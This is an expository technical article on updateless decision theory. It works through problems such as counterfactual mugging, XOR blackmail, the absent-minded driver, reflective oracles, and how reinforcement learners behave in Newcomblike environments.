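1. By the second condition, V(π) = Σ P(w) · v(w, π(o(w))).
2. Group the worlds by the observation made in them. By the first condition, the groups are the same for every policy. The group for observation o contributes the sum of P(w) · v(w, π(o)) over the worlds in which the agent observes o.
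3. Since the prior does not depend on the policy, neither does the probability P(o) of the group. Taking it out as a factor gives V(π) = Σ P(o) · E[v(w, π(o)) | o], now summed over observations.
4. The term for o contains only one entry of the policy, π(o). Any combination of entries is a policy, so we can maximize each term separately. The factor P(o) is positive and does not change which action is best.

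Suppose carrying an umbrella has utility −2 and getting wet has utility −10. The probability of a rain forecast is 0.4. It rains with probability 0.75 after a rain forecast and 1/6 after a dry forecast.

| Forecast | Updated value with umbrella | Updated value without | Contribution to V with umbrella | Contribution to V without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −2 | −7.5 | −0.8 | −3 |
| Dry | −2 | −1.67 | −1.2 | −1 |

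The best policy is to take the umbrella only if rain is forecast, and its value is −1.8. Updating leads to the same choices, because the last two columns are the middle two multiplied by 0.4 and 0.6.

Economists call the agreement between plans and later choices dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff describe it as the main justification for Bayesian updating, and note that it is implicit in the usual treatment of a sequence of choices as a single choice made in advance. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* also states that, for agents that maximize expected utility and update by adopting a new probability measure after each event, only Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent. UDT keeps the choice made in advance even in problems where updating would lead to a different one.

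The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An early move in an ordinary game affects what the player observes later, which violates the first condition, but updating does no harm. AlephNeil (2010) explains why in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* A player that forgets nothing, in a game whose only other moves are chance events, can work out the relative probabilities of its possible positions without knowing its own strategy. It can therefore solve the last decision first and work backwards. AlephNeil adds that each decision becomes a separate problem if utility is also a sum of amounts earned at each move. Forgetting can make this method fail, and so can what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", mechanisms that respond to the player's strategy whether or not the player has carried it out.

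### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) violates only the second condition. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100. On heads, Omega pays the agent 10,000 if the agent would have paid 100 on tails. The agent first hears of the game when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails.

| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Value |
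|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin alone determines whether the agent hears the request, so the first condition holds. But the payoff on heads depends on how the agent would respond to the request, which it never hears in that world. Paying contributes ½ · (−100) + ½ · 10,000 to V. An agent that updates on tails drops the second term, compares −100 with 0, and refuses.

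Nesov ruled out several easy reasons to pay Omega the 100. The agent will never meet Omega again. The coin lands tails in almost all quantum many-worlds branches, so almost no other version of the agent exists to collect the 10,000. A contract that fined the agent 1,000 for refusing would make even an updating agent pay, but the agent learns of the game too late to sign one. Nesov left open whether giving up 100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

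A symmetrical version removes the gamble. Omega asks for 100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays 10,000 if the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updating agent refuses to pay once it knows how the coin landed, because paying costs 100 and brings nothing in that world. It is therefore certain to end with 0, when it could have been certain of 9,900.

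The standard theories can also change their advice as the original game proceeds. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* compares what they would commit to at different times, assuming that Omega makes its prediction from a copy of the agent:

| When the agent may commit itself | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega makes the copy | pays | pays | pays |
| After the copy, before the coin is revealed | refuses | pays | pays |
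| After the coin is revealed | refuses | refuses | pays |

A CDT agent considers only the effects of its choice, and it can no longer affect the copy once the copy exists. An EDT agent still treats its choice as evidence about the copy, until it learns that the coin landed tails and the copy no longer matters.

The refusals in the last row depend on the agent being sure that it is not the copy. Suppose that on heads Omega simulates the agent hearing the request, and that on hearing it the agent assigns probability ½ to being in the simulation. A CDT agent then values paying at ½ · (−100) + ½ · 10,000 = 4,950, so it pays, because a payment in the simulation causes Omega to hand over the 10,000. The second condition holds again, since the agent hears the request in both worlds. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024)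 starts from the same idea in Newcomb's problem and studies how it generalizes.

Whether UDT pays Omega depends on its prior. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who pays 10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of playing Omega's game. Being an agent that pays Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p), and being one that refuses is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. If p is higher, UDT refuses Omega even after meeting it. One commenter found it obviously wrong to still use the prior probability of No-mega after meeting Omega. Another replied that this probability is tiny, so Omega's game dominates the calculation. The second commenter thus defended the usual answer but conceded that it depends on the prior.

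### A letter whose arrival depends on the reply

XOR blackmail, which Diffractor also describes, violates only the first condition. A house has termites with probability 1%, and termites cost 10,000. Omega sends the owner a letter if either the house has termites or the owner would respond to the letter by sending 100, but not both. The letter truthfully explains this rule.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Value |
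|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | no letter, −10,000 | letter, −100 | −199 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | letter, −10,000 | no letter, 0 | −100 |

In each world, the policy matters only through a payment the owner actually makes, so the second condition holds. But the policy determines in which world the letter arrives. An owner whose policy is to pay receives it in a house without termites, and one whose policy is to refuse receives it in a house with them. The second step of the proof, which groups the worlds by observation, therefore gives different groups for different policies.

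EDT updates on the letter and then compares −100, the payoff if it pays, with −10,000, the payoff if it refuses. It pays, although paying does nothing about termites. UDT compares −199 with −100 and refuses. (CDT refuses too, because the payment cannot affect the termites.)

### Copies that must act differently

In all these problems, it is enough to drop the update and still choose one action at a time. Wei Dai's original UDT, now called UDT1 or UDT1.0, does this by taking, on observing o, the action a with the highest E[U | π(o) = a], calculated from the prior. In 2010 Wei Dai found a counterexample to his assumption that an agent choosing each action this way would automatically arrive at the best policy.

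Omega copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each receives $10. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

Consider how UDT1 reasons when it observes the number 1. It has to work out what its choice implies about the other copy's choice:

- Suppose that choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B. Both options then seem to yield nothing.
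- Suppose instead that choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B. By symmetry, choosing B implies that the other copy chooses A. Both options then seem to yield $10, so UDT1 is indifferent and may as well choose A. The copy with the number 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, and neither receives anything.

Wei Dai's repair, UDT1.1, ignores the observation at first and compares complete maps from numbers to choices:

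| Choice on observing 1 | Choice on observing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps are tied for best. Both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, say in favor of the third row. Each copy looks up its own number only after the search, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. The repair relies on the copies having the same code. If one of them broke the tie in favor of the fourth row, both would choose A or both would choose B.

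In discussion, a defender of UDT1 pointed out that some UDT1 agents do solve the problem. An agent that initially believes it chooses A on observing 1 and B on observing 2 will find each choice best and make it. Another commenter objected that this builds the solution into the agent's initial beliefs. An agent with the opposite beliefs would do equally well, and the decision rule explains neither set of beliefs.

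UDT1 can also coordinate on a suboptimal policy. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the opposite result makes a different request. The best policy is to ask for $20 on both results. Suppose UDT1 assigns probability q to the simulation asking for $20, regardless of what UDT1 itself requests. Asking for $20 is then worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so UDT1 asks for $10 whenever q is below 1/3. If it does so on both results, the simulation also asks for $10, as UDT1 thought likely.

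Diffractor explains this by treating the agent in each situation as a separate player in a game. Without updating, all the players have the same utility function, but the game can still have one equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. UDT1 acts like one of these players, taking the others' moves as given, while UDT1.1 chooses all the players' moves together.

How much of the policy the agent must consider at once depends on the form of V:

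| Form of V | Sufficient method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One term for each observation, from the worlds where the agent makes it | update, then choose each action | umbrella |
| One term for each observation, with contributions from other worlds | choose each action by the prior | counterfactual mugging |
| Terms that combine the responses to several observations | choose the whole policy | Wei Dai's copies |

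(The second row also requires that the agent not treat its response to one observation as evidence about its response to another.)

Forgetting can cause the same trouble with only one observation. Suppose that a driver comes to two identical exits in turn and cannot remember at the second whether it has passed the first. Its policy then has a single entry, which it may use twice. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If a driver whose policy is to leave considers driving on at just one exit, and assumes that it will follow its policy at the other, it expects to leave at the second exit and get 0. So it sticks to leaving and gets 1, although it would get 2 with the policy of driving on.

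### What it means to condition on a policy

The formula for V assumes that u(w, π) is known. An agent may instead start with ordinary probabilities for events, including its own actions, and have to work out what following a policy would mean. Abram Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, based mainly on Garrabrant's ideas, shows that these probabilities may not determine the answer, even without logical uncertainty.

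An agent may receive a pile of money, and if it does, it can perform a happy dance. Dancing is embarrassing, so money without a dance is worth $1,000 and money with a dance $900. No money is worth $0. The agent's prior is:

- no money: 0.5
- money and no dance: 0.1
- money and a dance: 0.4

Nothing in the story suggests that dancing makes the money more likely, so the agent should not dance. The simplest way to condition on the policy of dancing is to condition on the statement "if there is money, the agent dances". This statement is false only if there is money and the agent doesn't dance. After ruling out that case and rescaling, the probability of money is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the expected utility of the policy is $400. Conditioning likewise on the policy of not dancing rules out the case where there is money and the agent dances, which is the more likely way to have money. The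 probability of money falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and the expected utility is about $167. The agent decides to dance because it counts the absence of money as evidence for whichever policy it is considering.

Another method keeps the probability of money at 0.5 and sets the probability of dancing, given money, to one or zero. This gives the correct values, $450 for dancing and $500 for not dancing. But the method fails in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing the box full. One-boxing corresponds to dancing there and makes the money more likely, but this method always leaves the probability of money unchanged.

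No method that uses only the three probabilities can succeed in both problems, because both can have the same probabilities. To see this, we can add the missing fact of whether the agent *would* dance if it saw the money. This is true or false even when there is no money. In the first story below, a coin flip determines whether there is money. In the second, a fallible predictor gives money to 80% of agents that would dance and 20% of those that would not.

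| | Would dance, money | Would dance, no money | Would not dance, money | Would not dance, no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Predictor | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In both stories, money with a dance has probability 0.4, money without a dance 0.1, and no money 0.5. But conditioning on the agent's policy gives different expected values in the two stories. With the coin, the policy of dancing is worth $450 and the policy of not dancing $500. With the predictor, dancing is worth $720 and not dancing $200.

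In the post, Demski calls facts of this kind observation counterfactuals and considers them the right objects to condition on, but admits that they are almost as mysterious as stipulating the probability of everything under each policy, because it is unclear where the agent's beliefs about the correlation come from. In the formula for V, the same information is implicit in u.

A commenter objected that an updateless agent would never dance and should know this about itself, so the prior is unreasonable. Demski conceded the point but replied that self-knowledge does not fix the simplest method. If the agent is certain that it dances when there is money, conditioning on not dancing leaves only worlds without money. It then expects $450 from dancing and $0 from not dancing, so it dances. If it is certain that it does not dance, it expects $0 from dancing and $500 from not dancing, so it does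 not dance. Either belief makes itself true. One could tell the agent to adopt the better of the two, but comparing them requires more than a probability distribution over actions and outcomes.

### Why UDT's class of fair problems is wider

In the wider class of problems that Yudkowsky counted as fair to UDT, u(w, π) may depend on every entry of π, including entries for observations that the agent does not make in w. Counterfactual mugging belongs only to this wider class, since the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. An updating agent that refuses to pay can call the problem unfair, because it lost the 10,000 over a response it never had to give. UDT cannot make this objection, because the problem is in the class counted as fair to it, and does not need to, because it would pay on tails and so receives the 10,000 on heads.

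The wider class is hard to handle because it contains so many problems. As Diffractor points out, if Omega can predict an agent in four situations with two actions each, it can attach any payoff to each of the sixteen policies. For every policy, there is an environment that rewards that policy and punishes all others. Without further restrictions, finding the best policy may mean checking all of them, and their number grows very quickly with the length of the problem. For example, an agent that chooses between two actions after every history of fewer than five yes-or-no observations has 31 histories to plan for and more than two billion policies.

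The agent also has to know the payoffs. Diffractor remarks that UDT1.1, although it does not learn from observations, relies on a huge amount of information about the environment, which the problem description supplies at the start. Policy-level extensionality guarantees that a best policy exists but does not help the agent find it.

### Copies with different payoffs

Wei Dai's two copies wanted the same thing. jackmastermind (2025), in *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, considers copies whose interests diverge once they learn their roles. Someone clones a deterministic agent and randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role and then cooperates or defects without communicating. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the guard always gets one more than an inmate would in the same position:

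| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

An agent using functional decision theory (FDT), as Yudkowsky and Soares formalized it, considers what would happen if FDT returned a different output for the agent's own observation. The guard and the inmate have different observations, so changing the output for one does not change the output for the other. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other copy does. jackmastermind concludes that both defect, and that an agent who foresaw the game would rather commit to cooperating in either role. A computation that influences both outputs would not make them cooperate, because FDT sets the output directly, which cuts its links to anything that produced it.

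Before the roles are assigned, the agent has an even chance of each, and it can compare whole policies:

| Policy as guard | Policy as inmate | Guard's payoff | Inmate's payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| cooperate | defect | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| defect | cooperate | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| defect | defect | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

UDT1.1 chooses the first row, but jackmastermind's explanation of why FDT does not needs a correction. The post assumes that FDT evaluates outcomes without updating on the role. Under that assumption, the guard would average over both roles, as in the last column. Cooperating would then give 3.5 rather than 0.5 if the inmate cooperates, and 0.5 rather than −0.5 if the inmate defects. UDT1 would therefore cooperate here, even though it chooses one output at a time. The copies defect only if each counts just the payoff of the role it has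 observed, so the defection in this game comes from updating.

A commenter also cited a footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper stating that their preferred version of FDT returns a policy. jackmastermind accepted that this version solves the problem and that the criticism applies only to the simpler formulation in the paper.

Choosing a policy works here because the copies share a prior in which each role has probability ½. If each copy had instead known its role from the start, the guard would prefer the third of the four policies, which gives it 6, and the inmate would prefer the second, which gives it 5. If each then carried out its own part of the policy it prefers, both would defect, just as if they had updated.

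The difficulty does not arise for agents that share a utility function. Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018) notes that when such agents all follow UDT, none of them can gain by switching to another strategy, and together they reach the best expected utility available to them. The result does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently. Slepnev thought that a decision theory should also handle games in which a group of players can jointly secure the best result for each member, but that UDT did not. AlephNeil similarly limited UDT to a single decision-maker, which has to treat everyone else as a mechanism whose behavior it can predict but whose aims play no part in its reasoning.

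## Random choice, continuity and learning

The optimality proof for modal UDT uses a finite payoff table with one entry for each action or policy. An agent that can randomize has infinitely many policies, because it can take an action with any probability from 0 to 1, and an agent that learns starts without the table. For such agents, assumptions about how the outcome varies with the agent's probabilities replace the assumption of provable extensionality.

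### The absent-minded driver

The earlier example of a driver that cannot tell two exits apart is a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997. In the original, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The policy is a single number p, the probability of driving on at an exit. Its value is

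V(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. A driver that always leaves gets 0, and one that always drives on gets 1. A driver with p = 2/3 gets twice the 2/3 it would get if the value were linear in p, so the payoffs of the two constant agents do not determine those of the mixtures. The value is quadratic in p because the driver uses the same entry of its policy twice.

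A deterministic agent can do equally well if it sees a fresh random number at each exit and its policy maps two thirds of the possible numbers to driving on. These numbers are part of the world w in the earlier formula for V. The numbers at the two exits must be independent, because if they were the same, the driver would either leave at the first exit or pass both, and could average at most 1.

A driver that reconsiders at an exit has no reason to abandon this policy. It always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so it can assign probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 to being at the first and second. Leaving now is worth 2/5 · 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which also averages 8/5. The title of a 2016 work cited by Cooper and colleagues states the general result that, in certain memoryless environments, every UDT policy is also a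 policy of causal decision theory (CDT) with this way of assigning probabilities. The converse fails because, in the earlier version of the problem, always leaving passes the same test but is not the best policy.

### Why continuity matters

A best policy always exists when there are finitely many policies, but may not exist when there are infinitely many. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the second box exactly when the agent's probability p of one-boxing is above 1/2. For such p the expected payoff is 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p), which rises towards 1,000,500 as p falls towards 1/2. At p = 1/2 the box is empty and the expected payoff drops to 500. Every policy can therefore be improved on, even though the outcome depends only on the agent's probabilities.

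Continuity rules this out. The probability distributions over a finite set of actions form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set has a maximum. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument for Newcomblike decision processes. These are Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent moving between states and collecting rewards, except that the transitions and rewards may also depend directly on the agent's policy. A process is continuous if both vary continuously with the policy.

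Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic because even a predictor that has the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from it. But the predictor can run the agent N times and count how often it one-boxes. If it fills the box when the agent one-boxes in most runs, the probability of a full box is a polynomial in p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, and a best policy exists for every N. For large N, the best p is just above 1/2, so the agent still gains by exploiting the steep rise in the probability of a full box near 1/2.

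Discontinuity can also leave an agent with no policy that it would still endorse after adopting it. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, the agent stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, and dies if Death has gone to the same city. Suppose Death goes to the city that the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the probabilities are equal. If the agent is more likely to flee, Damascus is safe and the agent should stay for certain. Otherwise, Aleppo is safe and the agent should flee for certain, so there is no probability of fleeing that the agent would endorse after adopting it.

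In the continuous version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent. If the agent chooses each city with probability 1/2, both are equally good. Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that policy. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has such a policy. The theorem applies to a rule F that assigns to each point x of a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set a non-empty convex subset F(x) of that set. If F has a closed graph (whenever xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), y is in F(x)), then some point x belongs to its own subset F(x).

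### Fixed points from reflective oracles

The same difficulty arises when programs predict one another's probabilities. Suppose a program queries whether it returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by randomizing. Given a program M and a threshold q, it answers 1 if M returns 1 with probability above q and 0 if the probability is below q. If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random. In this example, the oracle can answer 1 with probability 1/2, and the program then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

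Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, has used these oracles to model UDT. She recommends looking at the finite case, Taylor writes, in which a finite set of halting programs may ask about one another's output probabilities. There Kakutani's theorem gives a short existence proof:

1. The programs can make only finitely many different queries. An oracle is therefore a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, the probabilities with which it answers 1.
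2. Given such a list, each program returns 1 with a probability that is a polynomial in the listed numbers, so it varies continuously with them.
3. These probabilities determine which answers are acceptable. For each query the acceptable numbers are only 1, only 0, or the whole interval from 0 to 1 if the probability equals the threshold.
4. The acceptable lists form a non-empty convex set, and the conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold. Some list is therefore acceptable given the behaviour that it produces.

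Without the freedom to randomize at the threshold, the third step would allow a jump from 0 to 1, and the theorem would not apply.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1, whose expected utilities are u₀ and u₁. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. If each agent calculates u₁ and u₀ with the other agents' choices held fixed, the agents play a Nash equilibrium. Such an agent defects against its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

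Taylor's UDT version instead calculates the utilities by replacing the oracle's answer to the agent's own query with 1 wherever it occurs and running the world, then doing the same with 0. In Newcomb's problem, the action and the prediction are two calls to the oracle with the same query, so the replacement applies to both. One-boxing then yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

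The method fails if the predictor asks about the agent as a whole instead of repeating the query about E. The replacement doesn't affect that question, so the prediction looks fixed and two-boxing looks 1,000 better. In provability logic, GL's substitution rule would have let one formula replace the other, but here the result depends on how the question is written in the world program. This is because the altered oracle is no longer reflective and does not pass on the consequences of the change. Requiring a reflective oracle with the altered answer does not solve the problem in general, because such an oracle may not exist. For example, if M always returns 1, no reflective oracle answers 0 when asked whether M returns 1 with probability above 1/2.

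This agent also falls short in the absent-minded driver problem. It compares only "always drive on", worth 1, with "always leave", worth 0, so it always drives on and misses the optimal mixture, worth 4/3. The fixed point guarantees consistent predictions, but the agent must also compare mixtures to find the optimal one.

### Local affineness

Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote the sequence *UDT1.01* to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. Such an agent cannot compare every policy, so it helps if it can judge its action in one situation without knowing what it would do in all the others. Appel calls an environment *strongly locally affine* if, for every history h, the probability of each possible next observation is an affine function of the policy π, meaning a weighted sum of the policy's action probabilities plus a constant.

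Take two actions and two observations, numbered 0 and 1, and let π(g) be the probability of action 1 after history g. The condition is then that

P(observation 1 after h) = c(h) + Σ m(h, g) · π(g), summed over all histories g.

The number m(h, g) is the influence of the choice at g on what follows h, and it does not depend on the rest of the policy. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition because the probability that Omega pays on heads equals the probability that the agent pays on tails, so the influence is 1.

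The condition greatly shortens the description of an environment. For the earlier agent with 31 histories and over two billion policies, describing a general environment takes a probability for each history under each policy, or over 66 billion numbers. Describing an affine environment takes 31 influences and a constant for each history, or 992 numbers.

It also limits how much the agent's choices can matter to any one event:

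1. Fix h, and take the policy that chooses action 1 wherever the influence on h is positive and action 0 elsewhere. Compare it with the policy that chooses the opposite action everywhere.
2. The probability of observation 1 after h differs between the two policies by the sum of the absolute influences.
3. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this sum is at most 1.

This excludes a notorious trap for updateless agents, an environment that rewards one exact policy and punishes every deviation. An agent whose prior gives such an environment enough weight may follow that policy forever, because it never observes anything that shows its choices have stopped affecting the start. Suppose the probability of the reward is the product of the probabilities of the prescribed actions at 31 histories. This product is not affine. Its tangent at the prescribed policy is affine, but it gives each of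 the 31 histories an influence of 1, so deviating at two of them gives a "probability" of −1. Appel's weaker condition, plain local affineness, allows such numbers as long as they sum to 1 over the observations. Any smooth environment meets this condition once it is linearized around a known policy, so the condition does not exclude the trap.

The bound also answers a worry about UDT, that an agent might remain bound by the poor judgment of its earliest beliefs. As a rough measure, say that the start of time dominates the choice at g if the influence of g on the first observation exceeds the probability of reaching g. The expected number of such histories that the agent passes through is the sum of their probabilities. This is less than the sum of their influences, and so less than 1. The bound is an average, however. An agent on a very improbable path may let the start of time dominate its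 choices forever. (A full account would also add the influences on later events, weighted by their probabilities.)

Affine probabilities do not make expected utility affine. In Appel's Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. An unprepared monster yields 1 and a prepared one yields 0. Each probability is affine in p, but the value is

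V(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The best choice is p = 1/4, which is worth 9/16, compared with 1/2 for never fighting and 0 for always fighting. As with the driver, the value involves a product of two probabilities that depend on the same entry of the policy, so choosing each action separately does not always give the best policy.

Appel aims only for local improvement. The agent estimates its own policy and takes whichever action it would gain by taking slightly more often. Here it fights if it believes p is below 1/4, and otherwise plays safe. If it predicts itself well, its belief must stay close to 1/4, and it fights about a quarter of the time without needing a random number. This is an argument about what good predictions would lead to, not a theorem that the agent will be optimal. In the earlier version of the driver problem, with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, V(p) = 1 −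 p + 2p², which falls until p = 1/4, so a driver that believes it will almost certainly leave keeps leaving.

An agent that plans only part of its policy must also decide when to leave a choice to its later self. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, leaving the choice depends on the assumption that the expected utility of committing to an action now is no higher than the expected value of the later self's estimate for that action. The assumption fails against an opponent that can see present commitments but cannot predict later choices. It also fails if the later self's estimates will be wrong in a predictable way.

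### What learners that rate actions converge to

So far the agent has known how outcomes depend on its policy. Bell and colleagues ask what happens to ordinary reinforcement learners, which know nothing of predictors. These are not UDT agents. They keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. The main theorem has two hypotheses about the learner in a given process:

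- It is greedy in the limit. For any fixed margin, the probability that it takes an action whose estimate falls short of the best by at least that margin goes to 0.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges, they converge to the true values of the actions under the limiting policy.

If such a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. Standard methods such as Q-learning satisfy the second hypothesis in continuous processes if the learner stores its estimates in a table, tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates.

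This guarantees little, as Newcomb's problem shows. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with the same probability p, and the transparent box always holds 5.

| p | Average reward when one-boxing | Average reward when two-boxing | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

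The learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, whatever its current policy. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns half as much as the best policy. The process is continuous and treats agents with the same probabilities alike, so a best policy exists, but the learner cannot converge to it.

The result changes if the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, rather than just its probability. Rewards then depend only on the agent's action, and Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem. With an accurate predictor, the learner can see from its own records that one-boxing pays more.

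In other problems the only ratifiable policy is the best one. Bell and colleagues tested an asymmetric Death in Damascus in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still receives 5. If q is the probability of fleeing, the expected reward is 20q − 15q², five times the absent-minded driver's. Fleeing with probability 2/3 is therefore the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A softmax learner, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values, reliably converged to this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

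Continuity guarantees that a consistent policy exists, but a learner may not reach it. A learner that always gives almost all the probability to the action it currently rates highest cannot converge in the original Death in Damascus, because it never mixes evenly. Softmax learners can also fail to converge, as in the Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues constructed. It is a continuous process with three actions whose only strongly ratifiable policy gives each action probability 1/3. A softmax learner near that policy tends to move away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy almost surely does not converge if the learner explores infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for every action, and responds ever more sharply to differences between its estimates.

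The fault in Newcomb's problem is assigning values to actions when the reward depends on the policy. Bell and colleagues point to earlier work on learners that assign values to policies instead. These learners converge to the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. This approach is close to UDT's rule of comparing whole policies, but the number of policies again limits its use.

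Some environments depend on more than the agent's current action probabilities. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. Continuity in the agent's current action probabilities does not constrain these responses.

### Why low regret is a different standard

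Another tradition is to judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more total reward the best of a set of fixed strategies would have received in the same rounds. The regret must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer to show that no learner can guarantee this when the problem may depend on the learner's choice.

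A deterministic learner can fail the standard in a repeated evil problem. In each round, the universe computes which of two options the learner will take and puts a prize of 1 on the other. After T rounds the learner has earned nothing, but the prizes total T, so always taking the better option would have earned at least T/2. The learner can meet the standard if it has random noise that is independent of the decision problems, the same assumption that made Christiano's coin toss effective against an evil problem.

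Low regret still does not lead to one-boxing. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, regret is calculated with the contents of the boxes in each round held fixed, so every round of one-boxing adds 5 to the regret against two-boxing. Total regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds only if the fraction of rounds in which the learner one-boxes approaches zero. Regret is based on what another action would have earned in the same situations, whereas UDT also takes into account how another policy would have changed those situations.

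### Pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, is an attempt to combine learning with updateless choice. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the world incompletely, as a set of environments with no probabilities assigned to them, and the agent judges a policy by its worst result in the set. In the limit of patience, an agent that learns a class of such hypotheses does at least as well as each true hypothesis in the class lets it guarantee, even if none of its hypotheses is a fully correct description of the world.

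*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post on this theory, turns a problem with a predictor into such a set. For each policy that the predictor might expect, the set contains an environment with that expectation built in. If the agent ever acts against the expectation, it receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. An imagined adversary chooses the worst environment for the agent, so the adversary avoids Nirvana by choosing one whose expectation is correct.

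This works only if a wrong expectation has some chance of being exposed. The condition is *pseudocausality*. Let Θ(π) be the set of distributions over histories that a hypothesis allows under policy π, leaving aside the technical weights that the full definition attaches to them. The condition is:

If m is in Θ(π), and policy π′ could also produce every history to which m gives positive probability, then m is in Θ(π′).

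So if two policies differ only in situations of probability zero, the difference must not affect what the hypothesis allows.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor violates this. Omega puts 100 in a transparent box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box when the agent sees that the box is full. The other box holds 1.

| Policy | What happens | Payoff |
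|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | full box, one-boxes | 100 |
| Two-box in both cases | empty box, two-boxes | 1 |

An agent with the first policy could also produce the history in the second row, since it would two-box on seeing an empty box. Pseudocausality would therefore require the hypothesis to allow that history under the first policy. The adversary can then choose the environment in which two-boxing is predicted and show the agent an empty box, and nothing in the resulting history would reveal that the prediction was wrong. Both policies then have a worst case of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that UDT recommends.

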